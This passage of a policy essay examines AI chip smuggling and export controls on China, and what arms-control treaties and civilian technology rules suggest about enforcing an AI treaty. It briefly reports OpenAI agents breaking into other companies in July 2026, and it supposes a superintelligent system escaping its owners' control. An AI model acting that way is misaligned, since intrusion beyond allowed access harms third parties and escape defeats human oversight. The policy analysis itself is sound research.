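The second concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, with a low estimate of zero. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. But the new indictment describes Megaspeed as a company that "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology to China, as quoted in AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

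That indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI's total counts some servers twice. It alleges that the Chinese executive worked with Megaspeed to finance purchases of Supermicro servers, whereas in April Epoch AI had treated the two schemes as separate. Any overlap may be small, since earlier reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought its chips from Nvidia and another manufacturer.

Investigators noticed both schemes, but slowly. According to the original indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer had them all, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days. Prosecutors announced charges ten months later, by which time such a developer could have completed three runs. The charges may deter other smugglers, but they do not recover the chips. In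 Megaspeed's case, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

Smaller cases appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together, the two sums are less than 1% of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and it thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger.

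### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

None of these figures include chips that stay in another country while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. This avoids the controls because the company can train a model on the chips without importing them. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed it if the customer was not on a sanctions list and the use was not prohibited. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, called it "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

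The rule that closed most of this gap took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A customer with that many would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and ten years to reach 10^26. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a project between them.

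Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. In the rule, BIS also asserts that some past arrangements of this kind were already illegal, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

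The rule is weeks old, and its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants. Nobody has published a count of rented chips comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled ones, so China's effective compute before November exceeded the usual figures by an unknown amount.

### Weak enforcement and changes of policy

Chinese developers have obtained restricted or nearly restricted computing in several ways, and only one of them is a failure of enforcement.

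| Source of compute | Why the controls did not stop it | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Evasion | About 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
| H20s | Avoidance, through a chip designed to fit the limits | About 220,000 H100-equivalents before April 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | Avoidance, until November 2026 | Unknown |
| H200s | Change of policy | Up to about 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, few delivered to China |

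More inspectors would help only with the smuggling in the first row. Nvidia sold the H20 openly, and the government could have stopped it earlier by redrawing the limits, as it had done with the H800. The H200 sales were not circumvention, since the US government approved them. Because US policy allowed the H20 and H200 sales, they are not evidence that export controls are unenforceable.

Policy has changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally repealed most of it only in November 2026. Between those dates, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

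Policy and enforcement are sometimes hard to separate. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the department had the power and the information to act. An unusual line in BIS (2026), which announced the remote-access rule, points to the same dispute. It says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

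Policy changes also affect the amount of smuggling. When Washington cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025, banned chips became more attractive, and the Financial Times found that smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of them in about three months. Epoch AI converts that to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the computing power China had obtained from H20s since their introduction the year before. The ban therefore probably reduced China's supply, even though it encouraged smuggling.

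The government that wrote the export controls also relaxed them, partly because its largest chip company wanted the sales and partly because it wanted better relations with the country it was restricting. This is discouraging for anyone designing a limit on AI. It is also a different problem from the one usually raised against restrictions, which is that competing developers will get around them even when a government is trying to enforce them.

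### Whether the controls slowed China down

China has much less AI compute than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

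The smuggling estimates give a similar result for China as a whole. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's compute, the world had about 22 million at the end of 2025. China had about 1.9 million, or 8–9% of the total, and would have had 5–6% without smuggling. By the formula that relates extra compute to delay, smuggling gave China about five months of progress if training efficiency triples every year, or two to nine months across Epoch AI's range for that rate. This assumes every chip was available for training, which tends to overstate the gain.

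American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones, so the gap alone does not prove that the controls caused it. Prices are better evidence, because smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and nobody would pay that if lawful supply were adequate. On the same assumption about efficiency, a developer whose money buys half to two-thirds as much compute falls behind by four to eight months. The H20 cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as a smuggled server for the same raw speed, although its large memory made it better at running models than this comparison suggests.

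Export controls look less effective when judged by the models Chinese developers have released, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models despite the gap in compute. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Distillation and published research help developers who are behind make up for missing hardware, and chip controls don't restrict either.

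Sceptics can point out that four years of controls have not kept China from building models close to the frontier. Defenders can reply that Chinese developers might have been level or ahead if they'd had as many chips as they wanted, and that compute also determines how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. There is no comparison case to show how China would have done without the controls. Still, there is strong evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips, but only weak evidence that the shortage has long delayed their models' capabilities.

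The controls would have been even less effective as a ban on dangerous training. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 30,000 H100s, less than 5% of the estimated number smuggled. Smuggling that many chips matters little for keeping American companies ahead, but a great deal if the goal is to prevent even one dangerous model.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Nvidia has mainly argued that the controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding that market would be "a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers build everything on Huawei's chips, the United States loses the revenue and the ability to cut them off later. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but Sastry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to controls on compute, warned of the same risk.

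Chinese developers are replacing Nvidia chips with domestic ones. By August, when the first H200s arrived, James judged that it was already too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had cornered the market. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one because the chips need to exchange less data, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia at the frontier.

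It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China had made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan seven years before the chip controls began. When the United States relaxed the controls and allowed the H20 again, China restricted it, and later admitted the H200 only case by case. Selling China more American chips did little to keep it dependent on them, at least by 2025. China may have already decided, because of the earlier controls, not to rely on American suppliers, in which case relaxing the controls came too late to change that.

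Huawei has willing buyers for its domestic substitutes, but its output is small, partly because of restrictions on chip-making equipment. A ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market, but a ban on equipment makes it harder for them to supply that market. The MATCH Act would strengthen the equipment restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that lawmakers had softened the bill but that it would still block several critical tools that China can buy today.

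## How far arms-control agreements have held

Chip export controls are meant to restrain a country that has not agreed to them, whereas arms-control agreements limit the governments that accept them, as a treaty on AI would. Sceptics such as James Miller expect most countries to cheat on such a treaty. Governments have made well over a hundred arms-control agreements since 1817, which provide a long record for judging this prediction.

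### When governments keep to limits on weapons

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an agreement holds only if governments want the limit and are able to keep it. Governments are most willing to give up a weapon that has little military value and that people find horrifying because it causes needless suffering, cannot be used without harming civilians, or could set off a war. They usually keep a weapon that is both horrifying and valuable. Nuclear weapons are much more horrifying than chemical ones, yet almost every government has renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals because nothing else gives them as much political influence.

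Arms limits are easier to keep when the rule is simple, few countries have to agree to it, and each can check on the others. Total bans have survived wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, for example, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets in each other's territory. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

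Reciprocity, the expectation that an opponent will answer a violation in kind, seems to matter more than whether an agreement is legally binding. The political scientist James Morrow measured how far each side respected the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He assessed each pair of enemies separately on nine issues, including prisoners of war and the protection of civilians, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

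Compliance was still better when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow and Jo (2006) suggest that a written rule strengthens reciprocity by making clear what counts as a violation. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply, but that ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. Compliance was worst with rules that individual soldiers could break on their own. In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow adds that violations tend to come early in a war.

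### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Governments seldom let each other inspect everything, even when they fear cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an inspection proving a country's compliance may also reveal how to attack it.

In their model, one country could arm in secret while another watches it. Work on the forbidden weapon costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If the work has not yet succeeded, the watching country detects it with probability τ. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is also the most that the watching country can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the agreement can hold if

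[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheating country can expect to lose, either because the weapon appears and everyone sees it or because the other country discovers the work before then. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of cheating.

With made-up values of 10 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k, an 11% chance of detection is enough to keep the country from cheating if secret work has a 10% chance of success per period. If the chance of success is 20%, the chance of detection has to reach 38%, and at 30% it has to reach 71%. At 40%, even certain detection is not enough, because the weapon may be ready before anyone can react. Monitoring therefore has to be much better for weapons that a country can build quickly.

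Inspections make cheating on an arms-control agreement easier to detect, but they also show the inspecting country its rival's weaknesses. If they reveal enough, that country gains more by exploiting the weaknesses than by keeping the agreement. No agreement can work if detecting cheating requires inspections that reveal that much.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was supporting plots against Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the security office that both concealed weapons and protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt,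 which helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without using inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country could use conscription and civilian aircraft factories to expand its forces quickly, and inspections strict enough to catch this would have exposed too much.

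In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend this argument to 24 military technologies. They ask whether an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a country's armed forces and economy use it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since a civilian enrichment plant can make material for bombs. But the technology has only a few uses, so inspectors at a power station learn little about tanks or submarines, and governments could tolerate inspections. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that were both widely used and hard to distinguish, such as cyber weapons and drones. They place AI in this "dead zone" and expect efforts to control it to fail.

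That conclusion fits military software better than it fits the training of frontier models. Nobody can tell from outside whether a drone is flying itself, but large data centres are fairly easy to find. Checking what their chips are doing is harder and could expose a company's most valuable secrets.

### Two centuries of agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database kept at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40% had no oversight: no inspections, no duty to report and no procedure for raising concerns. Governments concluded 17 agreements with strong verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. These figures count only new agreements, and some older ones with inspectors still operate. The study came out of a two-day research event, so its categories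 are probably rough.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of methods and the depth of inspectors' access. Two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), scored highest, followed by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). None of the four still operates. START I and New START expired, and the United States withdrew from the other two. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82 and is still in force.

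A government can use good verification to find out whether its rival is cheating, but it may stop wanting the agreement for other reasons. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while the other members promised never to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

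President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them in 2026. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

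It is hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and sign, while the 20 that want them stay out. The members will have a perfect record even if the treaty has no effect. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

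Countries that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. To account for this, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 how likely each country was to join, then compared members with similar non-members. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may still have differed in ways that nobody could measure, but any such difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

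*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None of them is known to have diverted a significant amount of nuclear material from a site under full inspection. They mostly built secret sites instead, which inspectors could hardly detect under the early inspection agreements.

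Of the countries that secretly pursued nuclear weapons in breach of agreements, Iraq came closest to succeeding. It did some of the work in buildings next to those that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting. The outside world discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agreements had concentrated on sites that governments declared. Their negotiators had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would report any secret plants, that few countries could build them, and that no government would let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

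The discovery led to much stronger inspections. Agreements called Additional Protocols, which date from the late 1990s, let inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples. Inspectors used these powers to find traces of undeclared nuclear activity at three sites in Iran.

North Korea built a nuclear weapon even though inspectors had caught it cheating. The first IAEA inspections found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

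Baker finds that the strongest form of verification in each area of nuclear arms control has had no known major failure. A network of about 300 sensors, built to monitor a test ban that has never entered into force, detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Still, there is no known case of a country trying to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant under an Additional Protocol, so the best inspections have had little testing. These inspections also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear activities.

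A well-hidden programme would be missing from this record, but Baker thinks there are probably few, because a bomb can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a developer could use a secret model to improve its products or research.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme employed more than 50,000 people, produced huge amounts of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles.

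Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. They had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the most troubling case for anyone relying on whistleblowers, since tens of thousands of people kept it secret for about sixteen years. But Soviet scientists risked much more by talking than an engineer in California would, so the comparison applies best to a state project in a closed country. The Biological Weapons Convention survived, but it still has no inspections. The United States rejected a verification protocol in 2001, arguing that a violator could still hide work at undeclared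 sites and citing concerns about commercial secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has much stronger powers. Its inspectors routinely visit sites, and a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at short notice. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, the last of them in the United States in 2023.

Syria's poor and isolated government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, most of its chemical arsenal, but its forces continued to attack people with chemical weapons. Investigators established that they had done so, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's rights under the convention. Stronger measures required action by the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

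Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA also has to refer serious violations to the Security Council. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

### Gas at Ypres

In an 1899 declaration, the European powers banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. Germany avoided the ban in April 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters at Ypres in Belgium and letting the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Lamberth and Scharre regard this as technically allowed, because the gas did not come from a projectile.

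Germany's gas attack was obvious without inspectors, so better verification would not have helped. A ban on all use of gas would at least have removed Germany's excuse. Germany might have gone ahead anyway, since it was looking for a weapon that would win the war and neither side yet knew how useful gas would be. Both sides soon used gas widely.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restored the prohibition in a broader form, banning any use of gas in war, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. Compute thresholds pose the same drafting problem, because a rule that covers only one method leaves developers free to use another.

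Other rules from that period failed because they became obsolete. One required submarines to surface and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to obey it at the start of the First World War, but found that even lightly armed merchant ships could sink its submarines once they surfaced.

### The end of New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The following February it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to respect the limits anyway, but each was less able to verify that the other was doing so.

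New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China.

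China has little reason to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the three presidents, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

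Some critics think arms-control treaties harm the countries that take them seriously. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since Washington did not withdraw until about five years after it accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. But the United States did notice the violation and eventually responded, and Baker tentatively judges that its monitoring was adequate.

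### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines completely. Members report on their own stockpiles, without routine inspections, and have destroyed more than 50 million mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of its neighbours decided that they might need mines to slow an attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They gave the six months' notice the treaty requires, so they broke no rule. A member at war cannot leave until the fighting ends. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending its participation, which the treaty does not provide for.

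About 160 countries remain in the treaty, but the five withdrew because the weapon had become valuable to them and the country they feared had never accepted the ban. Wan, Tefera and colleagues report that a similar ban on cluster munitions has 111 signatories. But Russia and Ukraine have both openly used the weapons. Both treaties are less effective at restraining the countries most likely to fight a major war.

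### The cases against the conditions

Scored roughly against Lamberth and Scharre's conditions, the agreements look like this:

| Agreement | Low military value | Seen as horrifying | Clear rule | Few parties needed | Verifiable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Unknown at the time | Yes | No | No | Yes, for use in battle | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by spies | Held until the mid-1930s |
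| NPT | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, better since the 1990s | Mostly held, four nuclear states outside |
| Biological weapons | For most states | Yes | Mostly | No | No | One enormous violation, still in force |
| Chemical weapons | For most states | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly held, Syria violated it |
| Landmines | Only until Russia invaded Ukraine, for some | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Five withdrawals, most members remain |
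| New START | No | Yes | Yes, but complicated | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | Expired in 2026 |

No single condition decides whether an agreement lasts. New START met more of the conditions than the NPT does, yet New START has ended and the NPT remains. One likely reason is that the NPT serves the strongest military powers, which kept their own weapons and wanted to stop others from getting any. They have been willing to pay for inspections and to punish countries that cheat. New START limited the strongest powers' own weapons, so it depended on their relations with each other.

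Secret cheating also explains only some of the failures. Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union evaded the rules, but Germany used a loophole, and the most recent agreements to fail ended openly, through expiry or withdrawal. Miller's prediction that most countries would cheat does not fit the nuclear record, since seven of the nearly 190 members of a nuclear treaty are known to have tried.

### How AI compares

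AI's military value makes it harder to restrict. Lamberth and Scharre note that many militaries see AI as a "game-changing" technology and will be reluctant to limit it. Their reluctance may depend on which AI a treaty covers, though. A government that expected a superintelligent system to escape its control would have no military use for one, since the system would threaten its owner as much as the enemy. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose depends on leaders believing this, and few have yet behaved as if they do.

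No AI incident has yet alarmed governments as much as the crises that led them to control nuclear weapons. Baker traces serious nuclear negotiations to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and stronger inspections to the discovery that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon in secret. OpenAI agents broke into other companies in July 2026, which led to investigations and a lawsuit, but nobody was killed. Governments may therefore not agree to an AI treaty until a worse accident happens, which is dangerous if that accident could be too severe to recover from.

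A compute threshold is a clear rule for AI, but it goes out of date quickly. The IAEA uses a comparable number for plutonium. It aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms, its estimate of what a country needs for one bomb. Critics say a skilled designer could build one with an eighth to a half of that, but physics keeps the true figure roughly constant. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds every year, as Scher and colleagues assume the required training compute does, 8 kilograms would become 33 grams after five years.

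An AI treaty would therefore need frequent updates, which are hard to agree on when every member has a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus. Russia has blocked updates to the control lists, and other members have had to make their own rules outside the arrangement.

The small number of parties is the feature of AI most favorable to an agreement. Fourteen of the roughly fifteen developers at or near the frontier are American or Chinese, so two governments could bind nearly all of them. Cold War arms control had the same advantage, since the superpowers could agree between themselves and then bring other countries along. But China refuses to freeze a nuclear balance in which it is far behind, and it may object to a freeze on AI for the same reason, since it has less than a tenth of the world's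 computing power.

Countries can accept unequal limits, at least for a while. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to about three-fifths of the American level, but it grew resentful and left the naval treaties in the mid-1930s.

Baker is cautiously optimistic that rules for large training runs can be verified. Governments have already told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their missile bases. Data centres are probably no more sensitive than these sites. Baker thinks inspectors still lack an affordable, secure way to check how the chips have been used without exposing the owner's data. Ordinary inspections would not be enough, because a developer could load different software after the inspectors left.

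Lamberth and Scharre add that a limit on large amounts of compute can work even if some chips get past it, because a few chips are useless to someone who needs thousands. The scale of chip smuggling into China has since weakened that argument.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can focus on scarce materials for decades, because even a country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Trained AI models, however, are easy to copy, so once one developer published a model with a particular capability, inspectors of AI training would lose much of their influence over that capability.

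Weapons earn their owners no money in peacetime, so the United States and Russia saved money by keeping fewer missiles, but a frontier AI developer that stops training gives up future sales. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the chemical industry accepted inspectors in its factories. However, the convention bans only a few products that most chemical companies don't want to make, while a limit on training would restrict the AI industry's main business.

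AI may also leave less time to respond to a violation. A new battleship took years to build, and North Korea needed more than three years after leaving the NPT to test a bomb, but a large training run takes about three months. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, λ is high, so an AI treaty needs better monitoring than most arms-control agreements have had. Reciprocity is also weaker, because rivals' threat to resume training does little to deter a government that expects to be far ahead by the time they discover its violation.

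An AI treaty may also have to meet a stricter standard than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most people regard that treaty as a success because nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of twenty or more. But if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, an AI treaty would have failed if nine countries still built such systems.

Governments find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, so in this respect it should be easier to restrict than weapons already in use. Jane Vaynman also argues in her 2026 book that a change of leader or domestic unrest can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

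Baker's main practical advice is to set up a limited inspection system early and leave room to expand it. Every strong system of nuclear verification replaced a weaker one, and governments accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Moving from the first comprehensive NPT inspections to the Additional Protocols took about 25 years, partly because each country had to approve the inspectors' new powers separately. An AI treaty would have to give its inspectors authority from the start to look for undeclared sites.

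## How far rules on other technologies have held

An AI treaty would bind governments, but most of the people training AI would work for companies. Governments and scientists have restricted several civilian technologies that private actors stood to gain from, and those cases are a better guide to how a company or laboratory behaves when it would benefit from breaking the rules.

### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

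The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, so a manufacturer cannot escape the rules by moving abroad, and richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. One of the restricted chemicals, CFC-11, was a standard gas for making insulating foam. The protocol required CFC-11 production to end by 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006.

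Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but without new production the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the decline had instead slowed, from about 0.85% a year in 2002–2012 to 0.4% a year in 2015–17. A simple model implied that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in air circulation could explain up to half of this rise. Old products would have had to start leaking implausibly fast to explain the rest, which left undeclared new production as the remaining explanation.

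The gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, so the gas was coming from the north. After 2012, autumn air samples in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 were also high in industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Two monitoring stations closer to the source then detected the pollution, and researchers used wind data to trace it to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40–60% of the global increase, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

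Investigators on the ground found evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 in foam, HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports. China's environment ministry disputed the findings from the air, but it agreed to build a monitoring network and raise the penalties. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measuring networks, gives emissions before, during and after the rise:

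| Tonnes of CFC-11 a year | 2008–12 | Peak years (from 2014) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56,000 | 70,000 | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The global figures are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes either way, though the changes between periods are more certain. Chinese inspectors found little illegal production compared with the measured rise, so most producers probably stopped before anyone caught them. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the global fall. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because the monitoring network has gaps.

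Global emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The illegal increase was about 4% of that peak, or 5–11% if it is counted as the gap between actual emissions and what they should have been by then. More of the gas remains in new foam and will leak out slowly. NOAA still expects the episode to add less than 2.5% to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, provided production does not restart.

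This was a good outcome for a rule against a harm that builds up gradually, but it would be a poor one for a rule against a single dangerous training run, because about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. That is enough time for twenty consecutive three-month training runs.

### Gene-edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so any child born from it can pass the change on to descendants. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports a 2020 survey of 106 countries. Seventy-five prohibited using germline editing to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly permitted it, but 28 had no relevant policy.

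In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. This became public because he wanted credit for the work. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but raised no public alarm. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice, and he served a three-year prison sentence, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

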